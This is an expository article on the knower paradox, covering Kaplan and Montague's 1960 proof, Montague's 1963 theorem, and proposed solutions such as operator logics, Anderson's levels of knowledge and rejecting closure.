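# The knower paradox: Kaplan and Montague's proof and the limits of self-knowledge

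## The paradox and its proof

The knower paradox is an argument in logic and epistemology that derives a contradiction from a few principles about knowledge, each of which looks harmless. The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published it in "A Paradox Regained" in 1960, and Montague added a closely related theorem in 1963. The paradox is related to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and the medieval logician Thomas Bradwardine had discussed a version of it in the *Insolubilia*.

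The simplest form of the argument uses the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence." Suppose somebody knows it. People can only know what is true, so the sentence is true and nobody knows it, which contradicts the supposition. Hence nobody knows it. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and anyone who has followed this reasoning has a proof of it. Proof gives knowledge, so somebody knows the sentence, and it is therefore false.

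One can object to "proof gives knowledge" with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in which a student correctly guesses that a step is valid and so proves a theorem without knowing it. This does little to resolve the paradox, which needs only one competent reader who isn't guessing. A better objection is that the argument is imprecise about what counts as a proof and which assumptions about knowledge a proof may use, and Kaplan and Montague made both precise.

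Frederic Fitch's knowability paradox is a different argument, which proves that if there are unknown truths, then there are unknowable ones. It doesn't use a self-referring sentence. Aldini, Alexander and Graziani point out in *Knowledge-of-own-factivity, the definition of surprise...* that it assumes that whatever people know is true, but not that anyone knows this principle.

### From a surprise examination to a single sentence

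Kaplan and Montague came to the paradox through a classroom puzzle that had been in print since 1948. A teacher tells a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday that there will be a test next week, and that nobody will know the day in advance. A student objects that a Friday test would be no surprise, because by Thursday only Friday would be left. With Friday ruled out, the class would know by Tuesday that a test still to come must be on Wednesday. With Wednesday ruled out too, the class could also foresee a Monday test. The student concludes that a surprise test is impossible. The teacher then gives the test on Wednesday, and it surprises everybody.

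Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and no agreed resolution, but identified what the student's argument requires. To rule out the last day, the student needs only the premise that there will be a test. Ruling out the day before it also requires the announcement's promise of surprise, which a last-day test would break. "Surprise" must therefore mean that the class cannot work out the day from this very announcement, so the announcement has to refer to itself.

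Kaplan and Montague made the self-reference explicit. Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox*, gives the version for a single day, in which the teacher announces roughly this: unless you know this statement to be false, you will have a test tomorrow, and you cannot know from this statement that you will. Write D for the announcement and E for "there will be a test tomorrow". Then D is true exactly when

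(you know that D is false) or (E is true, and you do not know that D implies E).

The shorter the week, the fewer clauses D has about tests. Kaplan and Montague saw that the number of days can be reduced to zero. Only the clause about D itself then remains, so D is true exactly when you know that D is false. The contradiction is still there, without the teacher or the test. This rules out many attempted solutions, at least for the purified puzzle, because they rely on the students' memory, their trust in the teacher or what they learn between Tuesday and Thursday, and the purified puzzle contains none of these.

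### Names for sentences

To turn "you know that D is false" into a formula, one has to treat "know" as either an operator or a predicate. A knowledge operator, written Kφ, attaches directly to a sentence φ, as "not" does. A knowledge predicate, written K(⌜φ⌝), attaches to a name of the sentence, as "is short" does in "'Snow is white' is short". Kaplan and Montague used a predicate.

There are good reasons to want a knowledge predicate. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, points to ordinary remarks such as "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too". An operator has no sentence to attach to here, and no finite list of sentences could replace the remark, since Sally can always learn something new. A predicate can express it easily: for every x, if Sally knows x, then John knows x.

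Arithmetic can supply names for sentences if each string of symbols is assigned a number from which the string can be recovered. The number assigned to φ is its Gödel code, ⌜φ⌝, and statements about sentences become statements about numbers. Kaplan and Montague assumed only what they called elementary syntax, a theory with names for expressions and axioms about how expressions fit together. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, note that Robinson arithmetic is enough. This weak theory of addition and multiplication has seven axioms and no principle of induction.

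Such a theory already contains self-reference by the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula P(x) with one free variable there is a sentence S such that S ↔ P(⌜S⌝) is a theorem. To prove the lemma, let d(m) be the code of the sentence obtained by taking the formula with code m and replacing its free variable with the numeral for m. A mechanical procedure computes d, so arithmetic can express it. Let h be the code of the formula P(d(x)). Replacing x with the numeral for h produces the sentence P(d(h)), whose code is d(h) by the definition of d. P(d(h)) is therefore equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property P, so it can serve as S.

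Banning self-referential sentences to avoid the paradox would mean giving up some arithmetic or restricting the new predicate K. By the lemma, addition and multiplication already make self-reference possible, without any special device.

### The principles about knowledge

Four principles appear in the two theorems. Factivity is the principle that what is known is true:

K(⌜φ⌝) → φ

Hardly anyone disputes it. Knowledge of factivity adds that each instance of factivity is itself a piece of knowledge:

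K(⌜K(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝)

Jerzak argues that instances of factivity hold necessarily, so a thinker with some schooling in epistemology should be able to know any given instance.

Closure, in the form that matters here, concerns what follows from a single known sentence. Let I(⌜φ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝) be the arithmetical formula expressing that ψ is derivable from φ, where the derivation may use logic and the axioms of arithmetic but no further assumption about knowledge. Then:

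K(⌜φ⌝) ∧ I(⌜φ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝) → K(⌜ψ⌝)

Epistemic logicians more often use the principle that anyone who knows both φ and φ → ψ also knows ψ. De Vos and colleagues observe that the closure assumption in the paradox is not an instance of this principle. Closure is plainly false of real people, who do not know every consequence of what they know. It describes an idealised knower with no limits of time or attention, and there are long disputes about whether even that knower must satisfy it.

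Necessitation is a rule of proof, where the other three are statements. Once φ is a theorem of the theory, one may add K(⌜φ⌝) as a theorem:

from ⊢ φ, infer ⊢ K(⌜φ⌝)

The rule applies only to theorems. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, stresses that the rule does not justify φ → K(⌜φ⌝), which would mean that every truth is known.

### The proof of 1960

Kaplan and Montague's sentence is the zero-day announcement. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "the negation of the sentence with code x is known", yields a sentence D with

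D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝)

They then assume three things:

- E₁: K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. This is factivity, for the one sentence ¬D.
- E₂: K(⌜E₁⌝). This is knowledge of factivity, for the same instance.
- E₃: I(⌜E₁⌝, ⌜¬D⌝) ∧ K(⌜E₁⌝) → K(⌜¬D⌝). This is closure, for the step from E₁ to ¬D.

With a few propositional steps merged, the derivation in de Vos and colleagues runs as follows.

| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
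| 1 | D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | D → K(⌜¬D⌝) | line 1 |
| 3 | K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D | E₁ |
| 4 | D → ¬D | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬D | line 4: whatever implies its own negation is false |
| 6 | I(⌜E₁⌝, ⌜¬D⌝) | lines 1 to 5 derive ¬D from E₁ |
| 7 | K(⌜E₁⌝) | E₂ |
| 8 | K(⌜¬D⌝) | lines 6 and 7 with E₃ |
| 9 | D | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | D ∧ ¬D | lines 5 and 9 |

Line 6 is the key step. Lines 1 to 5 use E₁ as a premise to show that D is false, which is unproblematic. Line 6 mentions this derivation rather than using it, by asserting that ¬D is derivable from E₁. Robinson arithmetic can prove this because it is strong enough to verify any particular derivation that exists. The rest of the argument depends on what the knower can do with E₁. If the knower never knew anything false but did not know E₁, no paradox would arise, because the argument would end at line 5.

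The proof uses only one instance of each principle, so it establishes a conflict between three particular sentences, E₁, E₂ and E₃. This is a stronger result than a conflict between the general principles. Anyone who wants to keep classical logic, arithmetic and the single predicate K has to say which of the three sentences is false. Showing that one of the principles fails in some other instance does not resolve the conflict.

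The contradiction also requires all three principles. Three interpretations of K, none of them a sensible account of knowledge, show that any two of the principles are consistent without the third. If K applied to no sentence, factivity and closure would hold trivially, and knowledge of factivity would fail. If K applied to every sentence, only factivity would fail. If K applied only to the instances of factivity, those instances would all be true and known, and closure would fail.

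Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, emphasizes that nothing in the derivation depends on K meaning "knows". If K means "Grim knows", the theorem is easy to dismiss, because closure fails for Grim as it does for other humans. But if K means "is knowable in principle" or "an omniscient being knows", human limitations no longer explain why one of the three principles should fail. Grim concludes that a knower who satisfies all three is impossible in the way a married bachelor is. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem does not establish whether omniscience or ideal rationality requires all three.

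### The shorter version

Most later writers use a different sentence. Applied to the formula ¬K(x), the diagonal lemma gives the knower sentence G:

G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝)

Let F be the instance of factivity for G, that is, K(⌜G⌝) → G. The contradiction now takes three steps.

1. Assume F. If K(⌜G⌝), then G by F, and then ¬K(⌜G⌝) by the equivalence. So ¬K(⌜G⌝), and therefore G.
2. Step 1 derives G from F with nothing but logic and arithmetic. F is known, by knowledge of factivity. So K(⌜G⌝), by closure.
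3. Step 1 also gave ¬K(⌜G⌝). Contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that commentators changed D to G through sloppy copying, by moving the negation sign from inside the knowledge claim to outside it, though it acknowledges that the result is cleaner. The change is formally harmless, because negating both sides of D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) gives ¬D ↔ ¬K(⌜¬D⌝), so ¬D is itself a knower sentence. In *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, Poggiolesi (2008) starts from a sentence of this form and recovers the original proof.

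A sceptic who denies that anybody knows anything is therefore in the same position with D, "this sentence is known to be false", as with G, "no one knows this very sentence". To call D false is to assert ¬D, and ¬D, like G, is true, supported by an argument and unknown. This counts against the encyclopedia entry, according to which the sceptic can hope to dispose of D (which comes out false) but is in trouble with G (which comes out true).

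### The liar and Tarski's theorem

Put "true" for "known" in G and the result is the liar. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can contain a predicate T for which every instance of the truth schema is a theorem:

T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence L such that L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝). The schema gives L ↔ T(⌜L⌝), which contradicts the first biconditional.

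Jerzak compares the two arguments by splitting the schema into its halves. The half that runs from T(⌜φ⌝) to φ has the same form as factivity. In the liar argument, it yields ¬T(⌜L⌝), and hence L, by the same reasoning as step 1 above. The other half, from φ to T(⌜φ⌝), then yields T(⌜L⌝), which completes the contradiction. Knowledge has no such principle, because there are truths that nobody knows. The knower argument instead gets from G to K(⌜G⌝) indirectly, using knowledge of factivity together with closure. G is known because it follows from something known.

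This is why the paradox is more than a restatement of the liar. One can avoid the contradiction in Tarski's theorem by rejecting the truth schema as too strong. For knowledge, the corresponding half of the schema, that every truth is known, is obviously too strong, but the contradiction still follows from premises that fall far short of omniscience. Jerzak takes the structure shared with the liar as a reason to expect a shared solution, one that changes the logic and keeps the principles about knowledge. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since closure and the knowledge of factivity are claims about knowers, and one could have reasons to doubt them that don't apply to truth.

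### Montague's theorem of 1963

Three years later Montague found that two assumptions are enough. Take a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, has every instance of factivity among its theorems, and is closed under necessitation. It is inconsistent. The proof, as Ghari gives it, again uses G:

1. G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K(⌜G⌝) → G, by factivity.
3. K(⌜G⌝) → ¬K(⌜G⌝), from 1 and 2.
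4. ¬K(⌜G⌝), from 3.
5. G, from 1 and 4.
6. K(⌜G⌝), from 5 by necessitation.
7. Contradiction, from 4 and 6.

Lines 1 to 5 follow the 1960 argument. That argument needed two premises about the knower to get from G to K(⌜G⌝), whereas this one applies the necessitation rule once. The rule is powerful because it covers everything the theory proves, including theorems that depend on the theory's own axioms about knowledge. G is such a theorem, since line 5 rests on line 2. If necessitation applied only to theorems of pure arithmetic, line 6 would not follow.

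As Gorbow notes, a single use of necessitation also yields knowledge of factivity, because factivity is an axiom. The 1963 theorem no longer assumes closure. Giving up closure therefore blocks the 1960 theorem but not the 1963 one, while giving up knowledge of factivity requires restricting necessitation as well.

Montague's later theorem contains Tarski's as a special case, and Ghari accordingly describes it as a generalisation of Tarski's. If a predicate T satisfies the whole truth schema, one half of the schema is factivity, and the other half gives necessitation, because it makes T(⌜φ⌝) a theorem whenever φ is one.

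Montague's own target was necessity. Philosophers who distrusted modal logic had a reason to treat "necessarily" as a predicate of sentences, because they could then keep ordinary extensional logic, with no special operators. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* calls this the direct-discourse approach. If K is read as "it is necessary that", factivity becomes the principle that what is necessary is true, and necessitation becomes the rule that theorems are necessary, a standard rule of modal logic. With knowledge, one can always reply that a particular thinker has failed to notice a theorem. Necessity does not depend on anybody's noticing anything, so it is much harder to see which of the two principles to give up. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, presents the result in the same sparse way, as Robinson arithmetic with one axiom schema and one rule, and treats it as a difficulty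 for predicates of necessity and of the a priori alike.

Montague concluded that necessity and related notions must be treated as operators rather than as predicates of sentences. An operator attaches to a sentence without naming it, so the diagonal lemma does not apply. *Operators in the paradox of the knower* (1993) calls this view "the current wisdom" and disputes it.

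## Restricting the language: operators and levels of knowledge

A strong argument for Montague's advice to treat knowledge and necessity as operators is that an operator can satisfy both of the principles that clash in his theorem. Logicians interpret Kφ using possible worlds. Kφ is true at a world when φ is true at every world accessible from it, meaning every world compatible with what the knower knows there. Factivity holds if every world is accessible from itself. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true at all worlds, and therefore at all accessible ones. The resulting system is called T. Its axioms for K are factivity, Kφ → φ, and distribution, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and it adds necessitation to the ordinary rules of inference. T is consistent because it has models.

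The knower sentence has no counterpart in T. As Stern notes in *The Truth on Predicates and Connectives*, the diagonal lemma applies only to predicates. No formula φ can be identical to ¬Kφ, because ¬Kφ is longer. T also cannot prove φ ↔ ¬Kφ for any φ, because Montague's argument would then make T inconsistent.

Such an equivalence can still be true by accident. Suppose worlds w and v are both accessible from w, only v is accessible from v, and the sentence p is true only at w. At w, p is true and Kp is false, because p is false at v, so p ↔ ¬Kp is true. At v, p and Kp are both false, so the equivalence is false. Since v is accessible from w, nobody at w knows the equivalence. An everyday example is "the number of hairs on Napoleon's head at Waterloo was even". If the number was even, this sentence is true and nobody knows it, although it does not refer to itself.

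T also proves that nobody could know the equivalence:

1. Suppose K(p ↔ ¬Kp).
2. (p ↔ ¬Kp) → p is a theorem of T. For suppose p ↔ ¬Kp. If Kp, then p by factivity, and then ¬Kp. So ¬Kp, and hence p.
3. By necessitation and distribution, K(p ↔ ¬Kp) → Kp. So Kp.
4. Factivity applied to line 1 gives p ↔ ¬Kp, and applied to Kp gives p. So ¬Kp, which contradicts line 3.

By step 2, the equivalence holds exactly when p is true but unknown, so the derivation is close to Fitch's argument that nobody can know of a particular truth that it is both true and unknown. If knowledge is a predicate, arithmetic proves the corresponding equivalence for G, and necessitation then lets us infer that it is known. Necessitation does not apply to the equivalence if knowledge is an operator, because the equivalence then holds at most in some worlds.

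### What operators cannot say

Attaching an operator to particular sentences cannot express a generalisation such as "John knows anything Sally knows". It also cannot express some of the beliefs that a computer program would need in order to reason about itself. Bolander's (2003) thesis on such programs, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, gives as examples the beliefs that some of the program's own beliefs are false and that Alice knows more about a problem than the program does.

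Adding variables that stand in the place of sentences restores generality. We can then write ∀p(K_S p → K_J p) to say that John knows everything Sally knows. But such variables can bring back paradox without any predicate of sentences, as Stern shows with an example that goes back to Arthur Prior. Suppose Prior's only thought is that either everything he is thinking now is false or everything Tarski will think in the next moment is false, but not both. If Tarski next thinks that 2 + 2 = 5, no contradiction follows. If Tarski thinks that snow is white, Prior's thought is true exactly when it is false.

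Some logics with such variables are consistent, notably those that identify a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. In these logics the awkward combination of thoughts has to be impossible, so Prior's thinking this would prevent Tarski from thinking about snow, which Stern finds absurd. The repair works for Sally and John alone. But it gives all logically equivalent sentences the same content, so anyone who knows one of them knows them all, which is true only of an idealised knower.

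### A predicate with the range of an operator

Many philosophers have accepted these drawbacks. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, reports that philosophers still have relatively little interest in treating modalities as predicates of sentences, chiefly because of Montague's theorem. Laan argues that this neglect is unwarranted.

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had shown in 1986 that the theorem does not rule out treating knowledge as a predicate. They kept the predicate but restricted factivity, distribution and necessitation to regular sentences, which are translations of operator formulas. The translation replaces each Kφ, from the inside out, with K(⌜φ⌝), so K(p → Kq) becomes K(⌜p → K(⌜q⌝)⌝). The restriction leaves all the theorems of arithmetic in place.

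If the operator logic is consistent, so is the restricted predicate theory. The proof starts from a possible-worlds model and interprets the predicate K at each world. K applies to the code of a regular sentence exactly when the corresponding operator formula is known at that world, and it applies to no other number. Every regular sentence then has the same truth value as its corresponding operator formula, so the restricted principles hold. The axioms of arithmetic also remain true, because they do not mention K.

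G is not regular. In a regular sentence, K always stands before the numeral for the code of another regular sentence, but the diagonal lemma produces ¬K(d(h)), where d(h) is a calculation whose result is the code of that same sentence. Replacing the calculation with its result would not make G regular, because the sentence would then have to contain the numeral for its own code, and under the usual codings that numeral is longer than the sentence. Arithmetic still proves G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝), but factivity no longer covers G, so the second line of Montague's proof, K(⌜G⌝) → G, is missing. In the model just described, G is true and unknown.

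This refutes the claim that a knowledge predicate must be inconsistent, but it doesn't justify the restriction. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, objects that axioms need some intuitive picture behind them, and that a picture which supports the principles for operators should support them for every sentence of the predicate language, unless it gives a reason to exclude some. The usual reason for factivity, that nobody can know a falsehood, applies to G as much as to any other sentence. The restriction also achieves less than it seems to. One can now write the sentence about Sally and John, but it isn't regular, because it applies the predicate to a variable. The theory therefore has no axiom that if somebody knows this sentence, it is true.

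### Self-reference by other means

Perlis also argues that operators are safe only while the rest of the language is expressively weak. People talk about wording, as in "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood". A language for common-sense reasoning should therefore be able to describe the result of substituting one expression for another, and to assert that result. Perlis adds to T a truth predicate, True, and a function that names the results of substitutions. The extended theory avoids the liar paradox by modifying the principle True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ when φ contains "not" directly before "True". With this change, the truth predicate is consistent by itself.

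Substitution now yields a sentence R that amounts to ¬K True(⌜R⌝), "it is not known that R is true". The "not" in R stands before K, so the restriction does not affect R, and True(⌜R⌝) ↔ R is a theorem. By necessitation and distribution, so is K True(⌜R⌝) ↔ KR. Hence R ↔ ¬KR is a theorem, and Montague's argument derives a contradiction from it. T and the truth predicate are therefore inconsistent together, although each is consistent on its own.

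This is the most damaging objection to operators, since nearly everyone needs a truth predicate for remarks such as "everything Sally said is true", and "K True" then functions as a knowledge predicate. One could make truth an operator too, but then the problem of generality returns. Perlis also constructs an operator that directly asserts the result of a substitution, without quotation or a truth predicate. It leads to a contradiction even without K, so it counts against unrestricted substitution and shows nothing about knowledge.

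In *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, Grim reached a similar conclusion without a truth predicate by using sentences themselves as codes. The paper extends Robinson arithmetic with variables for propositions. It makes two lists, one of all the formulas and one of all the closed formulas (those without free variables), and codes each formula as the closed formula at the same position in the second list. Because the code is a sentence, an operator can attach to it. Given a way to express how codes combine, the diagonal lemma holds for operators, which means that for any condition B, some sentence is equivalent to B applied to that sentence's code. If the operator means "the formula with this code is known", then factivity, closure and knowledge of a single tautology lead to a contradiction.

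As the paper acknowledges, this does not make ordinary modal logic inconsistent. In the same system, an operator that attaches to φ itself, rather than to φ's stand-in, can consistently obey the corresponding principles. One may also object that a sentence used as a code functions as a name, even though it is grammatically a sentence. The paper grants that this objection has some merit, but if so, the grammatical difference between operators and predicates cannot be what prevents the paradox. The paradox depends instead on whether the language allows a claim about knowledge to apply to itself, directly or through a code.

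Another way to avoid predicates of sentences is to say that people know propositions, which sentences merely express. Grim argued in 1988 that this gives no protection either, provided one can say which sentence expresses which proposition. Define a new predicate:

K*(⌜φ⌝): there is a proposition p such that φ expresses p, and p is known.

K* applies to sentences, so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence U with U ↔ K*(⌜¬U⌝). Factivity, knowledge of factivity and closure are as plausible for K* as they were for K, and the 1960 proof still works. Grim calls this the strengthened knower. A defender of propositions can say that ¬U expresses no proposition. But ¬U is derivable from an instance of factivity, and if that instance expresses a known proposition, the defender has to give up closure here. The defender can instead divide "expresses" into levels, none of which applies to sentences about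 itself. Grim finds the same solution for operators combined with variables for propositions, and concludes that both views need a hierarchy.

### Anderson's levels

Two hierarchies predate Grim's argument. Brian Skyrms published one in 1978 as an account of necessity and provability, and C. Anthony Anderson published the other in 1983 as a solution to the knower paradox. De Vos and colleagues describe both.

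Skyrms starts with a language that has no predicate for provability. The second layer adds the sentence Prov('φ') for each φ in the first, the third does the same for each φ in the second, and so on. Here 'φ' is a quotation and has no connection with Gödel codes. Arithmetic still allows self-reference through numerical codes, but Prov never applies to a number, so the diagonal lemma does not yield a sentence provably equivalent to its own unprovability in the sense of Prov. Each operator formula has a translation in some layer, much as in des Rivières and Levesque's system, but des Rivières and Levesque kept G in the language and withheld the principles from it.

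Anderson allows self-reference and divides knowledge itself. There is a series of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, together with a series of theories. K₀ covers what arithmetic proves. The theory T₀ consists of arithmetic plus factivity for K₀, and K₁ covers what T₀ proves. T₁ adds factivity for K₁, K₂ covers what T₁ proves, and the construction continues in this way. Every level satisfies factivity and closure. Since factivity for K₀ is an axiom of T₀, it is known at level 1:

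K₁(⌜K₀(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝)

The factivity of K₀ is not in general known at level 0, because arithmetic alone has no axioms about K₀. So the factivity of knowledge at each level can be known at the next level up, but not at the same level.

Suppose "known" in sentence D from the 1960 paper means "known at level 0", so that D ↔ K₀(⌜¬D⌝), and let E₁ be K₀(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. The proof runs unchanged to line 6 and then fails.

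| Line | Original proof | With levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ¬D | ¬D |
| 7 | K(⌜E₁⌝) | K₁(⌜E₁⌝) |
| 8 | K(⌜¬D⌝) | K₁(⌜¬D⌝) |
| 9 | D | does not follow: D requires K₀(⌜¬D⌝) |

So ¬D is true, and it is unknown at level 0 but known at level 1. The negation of a similar sentence about K₁ is first known at level 2. The levels may be stages in one person's reflection or separate knowers, possibly machines, arranged in order.

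Anderson motivates the levels with an idea from the logician John Myhill, that someone who understands a proof of something unknowable at one level comes to know it at the next. Poggiolesi objects that this changes the notion of proof halfway, for no good reason. De Vos and colleagues defend Anderson by comparing the levels to a familiar series of theories, in which one adds to arithmetic the statement that arithmetic is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on, so that each theory proves something its predecessor could not. The comparison shows that levels of provability exist, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary person who thinks "what I know is true" has thereby moved up a level.

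### Haack's criteria

The philosopher Susan Haack proposed three requirements for solving a paradox. A solution should include a consistent theory that shows which premise or inference to reject. It should explain, on grounds independent of the paradox, why that premise or inference is wrong. It should also have the right scope, so that it neither blocks reasoning worth keeping nor leaves closely related paradoxes unsolved.

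De Vos and colleagues find that both systems meet the first requirement, given that arithmetic is consistent. They judge that Skyrms's system provisionally fails the second, because his reasons for preferring predicates to operators are not reasons for excluding self-referring sentences. They also object that the system excludes harmless sentences, such as one equivalent to its own unprovability, along with paradoxical ones. This last objection seems too harsh. As they note, the system keeps the usual Gödel sentence, which uses arithmetic's own provability predicate. It lacks only a version with Skyrms's Prov, which it has to exclude because Prov satisfies both factivity and necessitation, and Montague's theorem would otherwise apply.

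Anderson's system does best of those they examine and meets all three requirements, at least provisionally. Their independent reason for rejecting knowledge of factivity is that it fails when "known" means "provable", because a theory does not in general prove that whatever it proves is true. This is a good reason only if knowledge is provability in some fixed theory. They also see a gap in Haack's list, which requires a reason to drop the old premise but not a reason to adopt its replacement. They observe that nobody has yet given a reason, independent of the paradox, for having multiple levels of knowledge. The gap matters because Walter Dean and Hidenori Kurokawa also reject the single knowledge predicate, but replace it with a different number of predicates.

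### Knowledge of all truths

Grim complains that "know" and "true" do not come with subscripts in ordinary speech. A more serious objection is that a hierarchy has no level at which one can say "God knows all truths". At every level some truth is unknown, as ¬D is at level 0. If the claim about God were true, God would have to know it too, and that would again require a higher level. Grim concludes that anyone who uses a hierarchy to escape the paradox must give up omniscience as incoherent.

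Tyler Burge proposed keeping such general claims, at least for truth, by reading them as schemata, with a subscript that is left open and filled in on each occasion of use. Grim replies that a schema is a pattern for making statements, not a statement itself, and that the contradictions return if the pattern is allowed to apply to itself.

A theologian might answer that God's knowledge is the whole series, so that God knows whatever is known at some level. Grim replies with the sentence S, "S is not known at any level". If S were known at some level, it would be true, and so not known at any. Hence S is not known at any level, and is therefore true. Assuming only factivity and a language in which one can refer to all levels at once, this argument shows that a being whose knowledge consists of such a series is not omniscient.

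Grim adds that "known at some level" also brings back the full knower paradox, but that requires more than the argument for S. That argument relies on every level being factive, so to know S by it, one would have to know, at some particular level, that all levels are factive. In Anderson's construction, at each level, one knows this only of the levels below. An omniscient being would have to know it of all levels, because it is true. An ideal reasoner who doesn't claim to know every truth would not have to, and the hierarchy remains consistent for such a reasoner. Still, nobody in the hierarchy can both state and know that everything they know is true, whereas untyped systems such as Gorbow's at least have a single predicate for stating it.

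## Keeping one knowledge predicate: which principle or rule to give up

If one knowledge predicate is to cover every sentence, including G, the proof of the contradiction must fail somewhere. Let F again be the instance of factivity for G, K(⌜G⌝) → G. The short version of the proof has four places where it could fail.

| Step | Ground | Proposal that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| F | factivity | state factivity with a truth predicate |
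| F implies G | classical logic and arithmetic | weaken the logic |
| F is known | knowledge of factivity | deny that every instance of factivity is known |
| G is known | closure | deny that knowledge extends to whatever follows from it |

### Giving up closure

Stephen Maitzen proposed giving up closure in 1998. On his proposal, F is true and known, and G follows from F, but nobody knows G. According to Jerzak, nobody in the debate seriously considers giving up factivity, so the choice is between giving up closure and giving up the knowledge of factivity, though that knowledge seems secure to many.

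Some philosophers doubt closure for reasons unrelated to the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* mentions analyses of knowledge with a tracking condition, which says roughly that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. By this standard, a zoo visitor can know that the animal in the pen is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule, because a good enough paint job would have fooled the visitor.

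This doesn't help with F and G. If factivity holds necessarily, so does F, and so does G, which follows from F and arithmetic. A condition about what you would believe if a sentence were false has no effect when the sentence could not have been false. Pointing out that small risks of error add up over many premises doesn't help either because, as Jerzak notes, that argument leaves single-premise closure untouched.

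Charles Cross replied to the case against closure in 2001 with a paradox that does not assume it. Cross's "knowledge-plus" applies to whatever is derivable from something known:

K⁺(x): for some y, y is known and x is derivable from y.

K⁺ is closed by definition, even if K is not. Stated with a knower sentence, the argument runs as follows.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G⁺ with G⁺ ↔ ¬K⁺(⌜G⁺⌝).
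2. Let F⁺ be K⁺(⌜G⁺⌝) → G⁺. F⁺ is true, because known sentences are true and derivation preserves truth.
3. F⁺ implies both ¬K⁺(⌜G⁺⌝) and G⁺, by the reasoning that led from F to G.
4. Suppose F⁺ is derivable from some known sentence y. Then G⁺ is derivable from y too, so K⁺(⌜G⁺⌝). This contradicts step 3.

Step 4 needs derivability to be transitive for every y, since the argument leaves y unspecified. Robinson arithmetic can verify any particular derivation, but because it lacks induction, one can't rely on it to prove a generalisation of this kind. According to its abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Knower paradox'*, Cross's 2012 correction adds transitivity as an assumption.

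So people who reject closure still have to deny that F⁺ follows from anything known. But if they can accept that, they could have kept closure and denied that F is known. Cross concludes that the original paradox does not support the case against closure.

Gabriel Uzquiano disputed this in 2004 and suggested that closure might be at fault after all. The weakest point in Cross's argument seems to be the supposition in step 4, which requires a single known sentence that implies F⁺. The obvious way to come to know F⁺ is to combine knowledge of two things, that whatever is known is true and that derivation preserves truth. Their conjunction would imply F⁺, but anyone who doubts closure may also doubt that knowing two things is enough for knowing their conjunction. F needs no such combination because it is an instance of factivity. It is therefore easier to deny that anything known implies F⁺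 than to deny that F is known, but Cross's reply depends on the two denials being about equally hard.

Opponents of closure also have to restrict necessitation, because Montague's 1963 theorem does without closure.

### Factive knowledge that the knower cannot vouch for

One can deny that F is known without denying factivity. Factivity requires that everything an agent knows be true, but it doesn't require the agent to know this about itself. Knowledge at the lowest of Anderson's levels, for example, is factive, but this is not known at that level.

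Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, proves that the same is possible for a more reflective agent. This agent knows arithmetic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows each of these things. The theory also includes factivity as an axiom about the agent, but the agent cannot use it, because necessitation applies only to theorems whose proofs do not use factivity.

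The consistency proof uses the ordinary natural numbers as the domain and lets K apply to exactly the consequences of the agent's axioms. Those axioms are true on this interpretation, so their consequences are true and factivity holds. G is true but unknown. F is also true, but the agent doesn't know it, because an agent who knew F would know G.

However, this agent lacks much more than F. As Alexander notes, Löb's theorem holds in the model, which here means that the agent knows K(⌜φ⌝) → φ only when it already knows φ. So it doesn't even know that if it knows that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

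Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, show that consistency doesn't depend on one particular choice of background principles. They use a version of the paradox without arithmetic, taking an atomic sentence p and assuming p ↔ K¬p, "this sentence is known to be false". The theory is inconsistent if the agent knows that its knowledge is factive, but consistent if its knowledge is factive and it doesn't know this. It then stays consistent when one adds any "generic" set of background principles. A set is generic if it is true of every agent who knows exactly the consequences of some theory containing that set, whatever else the theory contains and whatever the facts are. Closure and knowledge of logical truths together form a generic set. Positive introspection, the principle that whatever is known is known to be known, can be included in such a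 set under a slightly weaker definition.

Alexander also cites a theorem that Richmond Thomason proved in 1980. If an agent has closure, positive introspection and knowledge of logical truths, and accepts each instance of its own factivity, then it accepts every sentence. The theorem does not assume that the agent's knowledge is in fact factive, so accepting one's own factivity is a problem even without factivity itself. One could still blame positive introspection, which the knower paradox doesn't use.

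However, people do seem to know that knowledge is factive. Jerzak imagines a page with a starred sentence saying that you do not know the starred sentence. You seem to know that if you know this sentence, it is true, and also that it is true exactly when you don't know it. If you know both, a contradiction follows in a few lines of reasoning.

You can know that a sentence is true without knowing what it states if you don't understand it. For example, you can learn from a physicist that "Quarks are spin-1/2 particles" is true while having no idea what it means. But as Jerzak says, you understand every word of the starred sentence and know which sentence it refers to, so lack of understanding can't explain how you could know that it is true without knowing what it states.

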